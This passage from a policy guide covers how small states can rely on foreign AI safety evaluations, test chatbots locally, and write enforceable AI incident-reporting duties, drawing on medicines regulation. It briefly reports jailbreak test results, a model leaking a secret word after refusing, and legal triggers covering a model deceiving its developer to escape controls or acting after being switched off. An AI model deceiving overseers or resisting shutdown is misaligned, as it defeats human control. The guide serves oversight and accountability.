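The model is also only one part of the product. A supplier adds *system instructions*, hidden text that tells the model how to behave, and usually adds safety filters. It also chooses settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Any of these can change while the model stays the same.

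The international network of AI testing bodies has examined how much such details matter. In an exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), British, EU and Australian testers gave two open-source models the same 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature made one model significantly worse at the tasks and left the other unaffected. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the model's tools made no significant difference to either. A foreign report can therefore still be useful despite a small mismatch, but officials cannot know in advance which mismatch will matter.

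| What a medicines regulator compares | AI counterpart | How a small state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient and strength | Model version and settings | Name the dated version and the settings in the contract |
| Other ingredients | System instructions and filters | Require a signed declaration of differences from the tested product |
| Manufacturing process and suppliers | The company that hosts the model, and any further training it has done | Ask in the same declaration |
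| Intended use | The tasks and users that the evaluator had in mind | Compare the scope of the report with the contract |
| Behaviour in a hot climate | Behaviour in local languages and conditions | Test locally |

The check is easiest for models whose weights anyone can download. Officials can compute a *checksum*, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the evaluator's. With a rented model, they have to trust the supplier, but large developers sell dated versions that stay fixed until the developer retires them, so a contract can at least name one.

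Officials can also test the declaration cheaply. If the evaluator has published its questions, they can ask the product 50 of them before signing and again every month. Fifty questions would reveal only large changes, but those are the ones a ministry most needs to notice, such as when a model that used to refuse nearly all dangerous requests now answers a third of them.

### Getting the full report

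WHO regards lack of access to complete assessments as a major barrier to reliance. It tells regulators to start with the reference authority's public report and then ask the manufacturer for the full version. If the manufacturer does not have it, regulators should ask the reference authority, which may need the manufacturer's consent to share it. Companies usually agree because they want to sell the medicine.

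A ministry buying AI can use the same incentive by making the evaluation report a condition of the contract. This will work better with a developer than with a local reseller, which may never have seen the report. Reports on unreleased models are often confidential, and some parts should stay so. For example, the transcripts from a test of whether a model helps to make a nerve agent could serve as a recipe. The ministry needs only the test's conclusion.

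Even a long public report can omit what a buyer most needs. In the multilingual exercise that Singapore led in 2025, the network tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent, but it calls them Model A and Model B without identifying which is which. The anonymity makes sense because the network wanted to improve test methods rather than rank products, but a ministry choosing between the two can learn from the report only that one is considerably safer.

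If a supplier won't release a full report, officials can ask for a signed page with the following:

- the exact version tested, the date, and which filters were on
- the languages and tasks, with the number of questions and failures for each
- who judged the answers, and whether it was a person or another model
- what the testers did not cover or had no time for

A page that calls the product "robust" and gives no failure counts should carry no weight.

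### What foreign tests leave out

Most safety research still focuses on English, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes. The network's multilingual exercise was meant to help fill that gap. Network members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. People who knew each language judged the answers.

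Overall, Vij and colleagues found that other languages lagged slightly behind English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. But on jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the models differed by up to 31 points on a single type of harm, so results for one product are a poor guide to another in that language. On privacy, though, English trailed the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

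Kenya's reviewers found that the models sometimes switched to English, repeated the question back or gave part of a harmful answer before refusing. One model responded that it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The exercise ran each test once and had few reviewers per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a sharper contrast from a smaller experiment, which tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 percent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The rate was highest in Swahili and Bengali, at 10.7 percent each. If the English rate had really been 9.3 percent, the chance of no failures in 75 requests would have been less than one in a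 thousand. But software did both the translating and the judging, and it may have made more mistakes in some languages than in others.

Results are worse for *agents*, which are models that can use tools such as email or payment systems to carry out tasks. The network tested two of them in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other. These low rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete one. Results looked better in English for one model but not for the other.

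A state that lets software judge a model's answers in a language few developers work on could miss many of the model's failures. Testers often use a second model to mark answers because people are slow and expensive. In the multilingual exercise, this automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people rejected 81, of which the automated judge had accepted 40. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The true disagreement may be larger, since the Japanese reviewers could see the automated judge's verdict when they gave their own. In the test of agents, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

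Translation is not always enough, because some questions have different right answers in different places. The Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese prompts found that one about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright had expired. In medicine, such differences can be fatal. Rest and fluids may be sensible advice for a feverish child in London, but where malaria is common, the child needs a malaria test within a day, and a chatbot that gives the London advice there is dangerous even if the translation is perfect.

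The Indian version of a well-known bias test shows how much adaptation can involve. The original, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, was written for the United States. It gives a model a short story about two people and asks, for example, which of them committed a crime. If the story doesn't contain enough information to tell, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that keeps picking the person who fits a stereotype is biased. For *BharatBBQ*, Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) reviewed each story and removed those about stereotypes that are uncommon in India, such as that Jews are greedy. They also left out the American categories for race, replaced an American supermarket with an Indian one, and added Pakistanis to the groups targeted by stereotypes about terrorism. Finally, they wrote new stories about caste and region.

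Of the Indian test's 323 story templates, 164 came unchanged from the American test, 20 were adapted from it and 139 were new. Tomar and colleagues then translated the examples from English into seven Indian languages and tested five families of open models, which often showed more bias in Indian languages than in English. A straight translation of the American test would have contained no questions about caste, so it could not have detected caste bias in any model. Reusing about half the templates unchanged also saved India from repeating that work.

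A country may be able to adapt a test but not run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya judged Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents, but the reports do not record it running a model. Canada was in much the same position, so national income cannot fully explain the difference. The reports may also omit some work, and both countries may have chosen their roles.

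Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Only two were highly independent, and both controlled the design of the test as well as the money, data and computing power behind it. All twelve relied on time-limited grants, credits or other support. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead part of the work and keep the right to publish and to reuse the tests. A small state that joins such an exercise should ask for at least the right to reuse the tests, so that it can repeat them on the products it buys.

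### What the state can decide

Few states can keep an AI model off their market as they can a medicine. Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, but Italy had EU law and a large market behind it. For public purchases and licensed firms, where a low-capacity state does have power, officials can choose between several decisions:

| Evidence | Decision |
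|---|---|
| Same product, full report, same languages and uses | Accept the foreign findings |
| Same product, but new languages or uses | Accept the findings for what the report covers, and test the rest before use |
| Small declared differences | Repeat a sample of the evaluator's questions, then decide |
| No report, or a product that the supplier may change at will | Refuse the contract, or limit the product to tasks where a mistake does little harm |

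To keep the decision valid, the contract should name the model version, require 30 days' notice of any change and let the ministry test the new version before it goes live. The approval should lapse when the version changes or after 12 months, whichever comes first. The contract should also list permitted uses, because a chatbot that is good enough to explain clinic opening hours may still be unfit to suggest an insulin dose.

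The central bank and the health ministry can ask banks and hospitals for the same documents. A small clinic can rarely negotiate terms with a developer, so the health ministry could publish a list of versions it has checked and let clinics rely on that.

Some suppliers will refuse such terms. A ministry can then run a downloadable model on a local computer, where nothing changes unless its own staff change it. The model may be weaker, and the ministry will have to secure it, but the evaluation will stay valid much longer.

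### A health chatbot in the example state

The example state's health ministry wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions in three local languages. An evaluator on the state's list has tested the product with 5,000 health questions in English and found ten dangerous answers, a rate of 0.2 percent. The supplier declares that it has kept the same model version but rewritten the system instructions. Officials therefore repeat 50 of the evaluator's questions in English and find nothing unusual. They accept the report as evidence about the chatbot's answers in English and the model's general medical knowledge.

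The state runs its own local test. Nurses collect 300 real questions from clinics, 100 in each language, including 30 about pregnancy. Two nurses judge every answer independently, which takes each of them 25 hours at five minutes an answer. They find no dangerous answers.

It would be easy to conclude that the chatbot is safe in all three languages, but the test can't show that. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, and each answer is an independent draw, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is

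(1 − *p*)^*n*

With a true rate of 1 percent and 300 answers, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in every hundred questions would therefore pass without a single failure about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out only when the chance of such a lucky result is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^300 equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is just under 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of answers gives approximately the same rate.

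| Answers without a failure | Highest true rate still plausible | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | The pregnancy questions |
| 75 | 3.9 percent | The English part of the Llama test |
| 100 | 3.0 percent | One of the three local languages |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | The whole local test |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | Ten tests of the same size |

If patients ask 10,000 questions a month, a rate of 1 percent means 100 dangerous answers a month. The ministry also knows less about each language, and much less about pregnancy, than the total suggests. The highest plausible rate for the whole test would double to about 2 percent if the nurses overlooked half of the dangerous answers, as the automated judge did in that Japanese sample. If they had found three dangerous answers instead of none, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 percent, and the ministry could bar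 the chatbot from a subject if all three answers concerned it.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 questions resemble what patients will ask, so the nurses took them from clinics instead of inventing them. But people may ask a chatbot things they would never ask a nurse.

A test of 3,000 questions could rule out a rate of dangerous answers above 0.1 percent, but it would take each nurse 250 hours. The ministry can reach the same number more easily by starting with limited uses. It lets the chatbot give general advice and tell people when to go to a clinic. It forbids the chatbot from recommending doses and requires it to send any child with a fever for a malaria test. Every month the nurses then judge 300 real conversations chosen at random, with names removed to satisfy the privacy law. The total will reach 3,000 after nine months, which is enough to rule out the same rate if the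 nurses find no dangerous answers.

Results from different months can be combined only while the product stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the nurses can check at most 900 conversations on each version, and the highest plausible failure rate cannot fall below about 0.33 percent. The clause that fixes the version therefore matters as much to what the ministry can learn as the nurses' work does. Even a check of 3,000 conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 20,000, and the ministry will learn of that failure only if somebody reports it.

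## Writing an incident-reporting duty that can be enforced

A nurse who notices that a chatbot has suggested a fatal dose can protect that patient, but to protect others, the clinic has to tell someone who can warn other clinics or take the product out of use. Many governments have asked for such reports, but few have worded the request precisely enough to make clear when an organisation has breached it.

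### The four parts of the chain

A reporting duty needs an *addressee* that receives the report, a *trigger* that makes it due, a *deadline*, and a *consequence* for failing to report. According to Schwab and colleagues, the duty fails if any of these is missing. If a rule for hospitals names no addressee, a hospital can mention an incident to a friendly official and claim that it reported. If the trigger is vague, it can record a wrong dose as a nurse's mistake and not report it. Without a deadline it can delay the report indefinitely, and without a consequence it can ignore the deadline. Under EU privacy law, which has all four parts, a company that loses personal data must normally tell a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

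Rules on AI incidents rarely have all four. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, against 78 confirmed absences. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, while many of the others use words such as "promptly". Three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence, two in the EU AI Act and one covering Brazil's courts.

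Few of the duties in the sample fall on developers. Nine provisions apply to the company that provides the AI, and only three of these, all in EU law, are binding. Another eight apply to a public authority, and six of those are only promises of a reporting system that does not yet operate. The sample leaves out the United States and China, which also have binding duties for developers to report serious incidents. California's law covers frontier developers, and China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

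Korea's framework act on AI binds developers but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found in Korea is in voluntary guidance for financial companies, which specifies a supervisor and a trigger for reporting but sets no deadline or penalty. A draft ministry notice may close part of the gap.

### Rules a state could copy

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
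|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority of the member state where the incident happened | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Administrative fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
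| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
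| India's cyber rule | Organisations, to CERT-In, the national cyber response team | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | None in the AI guidance |
| Brazil's court rules | Courts, to the judiciary's governing council | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective orders |

The American reporting trigger is narrower than it looks. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a critical safety incident can be a model theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

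When the clock starts can matter as much as the length of the deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. The California text, as reproduced by CounselStack, counts from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company's lawyers more room to dispute when the deadline began.

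The EU rules divide the report into stages. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider may send an incomplete first report and add the rest later, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could spoil the investigation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that under the Code, developers send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a notification. If a small state sets a six-hour deadline for hospitals but does not read their reports until the following month, the deadline burdens the hospitals without any benefit.

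Article 73 may apply to few systems for now. The EU has postponed its obligations for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026).

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a *common reporting framework* with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can be compared. It does not require anyone to report. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's draft template and one from CSET. The Commission asks for the exact product, including its serial number and software version, but at first asks only briefly about causes. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system and whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. It also covers a wider range of victims, such as children and businesses,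 while the Commission concentrates on users. A low-capacity state could take a dozen of the OECD's fields, add the Commission's question about the version, and keep the definitions unchanged so that other countries can use its reports.

### What should count as an incident

A precise trigger can still miss the incidents that matter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) set eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point. Five incidents warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international action. The sample is small and the classifications depend on judgement, but they found four weaknesses in the EU and Californian rules.

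Most reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred. But a developer may see a model help somebody with a chemical weapon and have no way to know whether an attack followed. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the International Health Regulations, under which states must report even a single case of smallpox to the WHO, regardless of deaths.

The rules also treat each incident separately. At the peak of one episode, Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Each image might be scored as a modest harm, even though together they caused severe harm. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, already requires firms to add up related incidents with the same cause.

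Some reporting thresholds are hard to test. For example, a developer cannot easily tell from its data whether a model has led to a breach of fundamental-rights law. California's numerical thresholds are clear but very high. DORA sets several lower thresholds that are also measurable, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure that lasts more than 24 hours.

Finally, some harms have no starting date. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal rises in such harms above a baseline. A low-capacity state can't do this alone because it would need the developers' data, but it can count the reports it receives and treat three minor ones about the same product within a month as a serious incident.

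It is harder to decide whether to include *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. Dixon and Frase of CSET include them in their definition of an AI incident and argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents, however minor. Their list of report components covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. An earlier CSET framework by Hoffmann and Frase separates harms that have happened from harms that may yet happen, which would let an official sort the two on one form. The case for including near misses is that they are common and reveal a fault before it injures anyone. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

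The same numbers also give a reason not to require near-miss reports. Suppose that the example state receives 50 reports of actual harm a year, and that an official needs 15 minutes to read a report. At the hospital ratio, the state would also receive about 230 near-miss reports, which would take seven working days to read. At 300 to one, it would receive 15,000, which would take about 470 working days, more than the 420 days that all its officials together can give to AI.

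According to Schwab and colleagues, none of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU Code lets the developer judge whether a near miss undermines its safety case. Under Korea's non-binding guidance, financial companies should report as soon as an incident that could spread through the financial system "may occur".

The example state could borrow from the smallpox rule and make a short list of near misses reportable. The list would include a chatbot recommending more than the maximum dose of a medicine, whether or not a patient took the dose, and an AI system continuing to act after staff have switched it off. Reporting anything else could be voluntary.

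### Who has to report

The developer is the obvious candidate to report incidents, because it can see how the model behaved for every user and can repair it. But Gomez and colleagues describe a *detection asymmetry*, in which developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs of most kinds of incident, and have the least incentive to report them. That is a strong argument for a legal duty on developers in countries that can enforce one. Korea can at least write to a foreign developer's local representative, but the example state has no representative to contact.

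A *deployer*, the organisation that uses the product, knows less about the model but is more likely to see the patient. Automated monitoring misses many incidents, even at large companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Consumers also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of people with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency.

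Deployers can't say much about what caused an incident. A clinic may know only the product name shown on the screen, and its supplier may not know which model version was running at the time. So the clinic should report what happened, and the purchase contract should require the supplier to provide the technical details within a fixed time.

Within the country, a state could require incident reports from all deployers or only from licensed ones. A duty on all deployers would cover a shop that sells medicines with a chatbot's help, but it would need an act of parliament and inspectors to find such shops. A duty on banks, hospitals and clinics can start as a licence condition and be enforced through the licence. The state should start with these licensed deployers, but it shouldn't treat their reports as representative of the whole country.

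### A new channel or a borrowed one

The EU and Brazil's courts built their own channels for reporting AI incidents. India, Israel and Korea mostly use existing channels meant for reporting other things, such as cyberattacks, privacy breaches or suspicious payments. Schwab and colleagues counted eight channels reused this way, seven of them set out in guidance rather than binding law.

Borrowing an existing reporting channel is quick and cheap, because the authority already has powers over the organisations that report to it and their staff know the form. But the duty to report is triggered only by the events the older rule was written to cover.

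Israel and India show how to reduce that weakness. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told reporting bodies to file a report whenever a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes, so that it can find those reports later. India includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that must be reported to CERT-In within six hours. Both rules widen what must be reported, but only within the existing regulator's subject. India's rule, for example, would not apply to a chatbot that gave bad advice if no attack was involved.

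A dedicated channel can cover every kind of harm and combine reports from different sectors. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body whose job is to do this across models and providers. But a new channel needs staff, and hospital workers who already report privacy breaches, drug reactions and deaths may resent a fourth form.

A single contact point avoids some of that trouble. Wei and Heim describe the National Response Center, run by the US Coast Guard, which takes reports of events as different as oil spills and railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. The example state's emergency response team could do this for AI, since it already receives incident reports. Its ten staff would need a list of contacts at the central bank and the ministries, and authority to call them at night.

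### Penalties or protection

Penalties seem to change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite an American study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. The conditions that triggered a report also mattered. Some states excused companies from reporting when the stolen data was encrypted, even if the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

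India's AI governance guidelines instead propose a national incident database to which organisations could report without fear of a penalty, and an advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure. The best evidence for this approach comes from aviation. American pilots and other staff can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA cannot fine anybody and removes names from the reports, and the regulator may not use them to punish people, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when American railways set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, so protection from punishment alone does not guarantee reports.

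Learning from incidents also conflicts with punishing those responsible. Wei and Heim found few systems that managed both, because people withhold information that may be used against them. One solution is to penalise failure to report but protect the report itself. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts this will hold in practice.

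In the example state, a clinic could lose its licence for hiding an incident, but the ministry would promise not to use the clinic's own report as evidence against it. The ministry could still act on medical records or witnesses, so reporting an incident wouldn't give a negligent clinic immunity. There might be no penalty for failing to report a near miss, since nobody was hurt and the ministry would rarely find out about a missing report.

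### Reports already filed abroad

The developer of a product used in the example state may already have reported the product's failures to authorities in the EU, California or New York. These jurisdictions have different rules on whether the example state may see those reports.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It also leaves the EU authorities free to issue warnings across borders. Oxford Law Blogs argues that in practice the article's balance between company secrets and effective enforcement is flawed even for regulators inside the EU, so an outsider should expect slow answers. To qualify, the example state would probably need to exempt these reports from its own freedom of information law and limit access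 to named officials.

California shares reports less widely. It may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A foreign ministry cannot get the reports through California's public records act either, because they are exempt. It will have only an anonymised annual summary, which State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as first due on 1 January 2027. A hospital cannot use a summary that names no product to decide what to switch off.

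New York looks more promising. Its office may send reports to "other governmental entities", and the provision does not limit these to American ones, though a cautious lawyer may read it that way. The office belongs to a department that supervises the New York branches of foreign banks and so already deals with regulators abroad. It may consider trade secrets and national security when deciding whether to share a report, and it can refuse. Its annual summaries start in 2028.

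It may be easier to get incident reports from the company than from the authority, because these confidentiality rules restrict what officials may pass on but don't stop a developer from disclosing its own incident. New York requires developers that choose to comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule to send the state a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government. The example state can put the same requirement in its purchasing contracts. A large developer may refuse to sign such a contract with a small customer, but the ministry would then know before it buys that it won't hear of failures elsewhere.

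The example state can also send reports abroad. The Californian and New York offices must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, but need not review them. Developers that signed the EU Code must let users and third parties report incidents to them. If the state's health ministry writes to such a developer about a serious injury, the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know, and it may then have to report the injury to the EU authorities.

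### Dangerous doses in 40 clinics

Suppose 40 private clinics in the example state buy a chatbot from a local reseller. It runs on an American developer's model, and the health ministry has no contract with either company. On day 1 the reseller updates the product, which starts recommending the adult dose of a malaria medicine for some small children. Nurses in the 40 clinics ask it for 200 children's doses a day, and four of the answers are dangerous. On day 2 a nurse spots one and corrects it. On day 6 a doctor at another clinic realises that a child who nearly died had received the dose the chatbot suggested.

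Clinics in this state already report treatment errors to the ministry every month, and the state's privacy law requires reports of data breaches within 72 hours.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No. One injured child is far below the threshold, and New York's law starts only in January 2027 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. The duty is to report to the member state where the incident happened | Nobody |
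| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Perhaps, if the developer learns of the injury | The AI Office, within 15 days of that; nobody has to tell the example state |
| Borrowed: privacy breach and cyber incident rules | No. No data leaked and nobody attacked a system | Nobody |
| Borrowed: monthly return of treatment errors | Yes, but as a nurse's mistake | The ministry, on day 30, with no mention of a chatbot |
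| Borrowed and adapted: the same return, with a question about AI and a 72-hour deadline for serious harm | Yes | The ministry, by day 9 |
| Dedicated: all deployers report serious AI incidents to the emergency response team within 72 hours | Yes | The response team, by day 9; it calls the ministry the same day |

If the ministry tells all 40 clinics to stop using the chatbot for doses as soon as it hears of the problem, the clinics will have received about 36 dangerous answers by day 9. Under the unchanged monthly return, they will have received 120 by day 30, and more after that, because nothing on the form points to the chatbot. If excessive doses had been on the list of reportable near misses, the ministry would have learned of the nurse's day 2 discovery by day 5, after about 20 dangerous answers.

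The adapted return and the dedicated channel do equally well here because they have the same trigger and deadline. The dedicated channel would do better if the reseller had also sold the chatbot to pharmacies and to a farming service that advises on pesticide doses. The health ministry's return would not cover the farmers, while the response team could notice that one product was behind both sets of reports. But the ministry can add a question and a deadline to its licence conditions within weeks, while the dedicated duty has to wait for parliament. The state should therefore adapt the return now and draft the statute afterwards.

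On day 9 the ministry also writes to the reseller and the developer. If the developer signed the Code and accepts that the injury counts as a reportable incident, the AI Office should hear by about day 24. The ministry asks for a copy of that report because other countries may use the same product. This timeline depends on the doctor having linked the child's illness to a chatbot and filled in the form on day 6.

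## Getting incident reports to arrive and learning from them

In the case of the 40 clinics, the health ministry learned of the chatbot's fault because one doctor linked a child's illness to it and filled in a form. Many doctors would not have made the link or filled in the form. Medicines regulators have collected similar reports for more than fifty years, and their experience suggests that a legal duty to report does little by itself to get people to do so.

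Barry, Olsson and colleagues interviewed staff at four medicines regulators in 2018 for *Comparative Assessment of the National Pharmacovigilance Systems in East Africa* (2020), and checked most of the answers against documents.

| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Tanzania | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per million people in a year | 35.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Does the law oblige drug companies to report? | No, only guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
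| Staff in the unit | 5 | 10, of whom 4 work on drug safety | 12 | 2 |
| How fully reporters fill in the form, from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.57 | No reports |
| Share of reports whose cause somebody assessed | 5.5% | 2.0% | 97% | No reports |

Kenya had the weakest law and by far the most reports. Tanzania had the most staff and required companies to send regular safety reviews of their products, but none had. This doesn't prove that the rules were useless, because Tanzania's were only months old and most reports come from clinics, which the company rules do not cover. Kenya's lead came mainly from its HIV programme, which sent 76 percent of its reports. Without those, Kenya would have had about eight per million, not much more than Ethiopia.

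### The path of a report

WHO founded its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968. To join, a country sends a letter from its health ministry and 20 reports in a standard format. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation with about 200 staff, runs the programme and its database, VigiBase. Members get software and training, and in return must send in their reports regularly.

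*Trends and Patterns of Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Sierra Leone* (Jalloh, Abiri et al., 2026) describes how a low-income country collects reports of suspected drug reactions. A nurse, field supervisor or patient reports to the national Pharmacy Board. A trained officer checks the report and enters it in VigiFlow, a web program linked to VigiBase. The report should give the patient's age and sex, the medicine and dose, the reaction, when it began and how it ended. The reporter only has to suspect that the medicine caused the reaction, not prove it.

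Membership of the programme has grown much faster than reporting. At the end of 2008 it had 91 member countries, only 12 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Assessment of global reporting of adverse drug reactions for anti-malarials*. It now has more than 180 member countries and regions.

### Judging a cause and finding a pattern

When officials assess a single report, they ask whether the medicine caused the harm. WHO's scale runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two more categories for reports that contain too little information. Officials consider whether the reaction began at a plausible time after the dose, whether the illness or another medicine could explain it, whether it faded when the patient stopped the medicine, and whether it returned when the patient took it again. Doctors rarely repeat a dose that seems to have harmed someone, so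 few cases reach "certain".

Some harms show up only in many reports together. Analysts look for them by comparing the number of reports of a reaction with the number they would expect. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction, *b* is the number that link it to other reactions, and *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other medicines. Suppose a database holds 200 reports on a malaria drug, 10 of which mention hearing loss, and 10,000 reports on other medicines, 100 of which mention it. Hearing loss appears in 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, so the ratio is 5. If reports on the malaria drug mentioned hearing loss at the same rate as reports on other medicines, analysts would expect only two such reports.

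Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, count a signal when there are at least five reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval is above 1. In the example the interval runs from about 2.6 to 9.4, so the drug would qualify. A signal is only a reason to investigate. Newspaper coverage of a reaction can increase reports of it, and many reports about one product can distort the comparison for all the others. For this reason, Panajotovikj and Mestres left COVID-19 vaccine reports, which made up 13.9 percent of VigiBase, out of their signal calculations.

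The ratio also does not measure how often the harm happens. *Serious adverse reactions associated with ivermectin*, which used VigiBase to study a drug against parasitic worms, notes that the database does not record how many people took the medicine. Ten reports of hearing loss would be alarming among 1,000 patients but much less so among ten million.

### How many reports arrive from poor countries

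*Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) found that African countries had supplied 0.88 percent of VigiBase's reports by September 2015 and 1.1 percent by October 2023. The number of reports from these countries quadrupled to 415,688 in those eight years, while the world's total tripled. Panajotovikj and Mestres put the African share at 1.6 percent at the end of 2025, excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports. The region has about 15 percent of the world's people.

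Poverty does not fully explain the low numbers. By August 2022, Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, had sent about 35,000 reports. Eritrea, one of the poorest countries in the world, had sent about 24,000 from a population of roughly 3.5 million. Eritrea has a panel that reviews possible signals, and its own reports revealed that a common malaria treatment could cause movement disorders in children and young adults.

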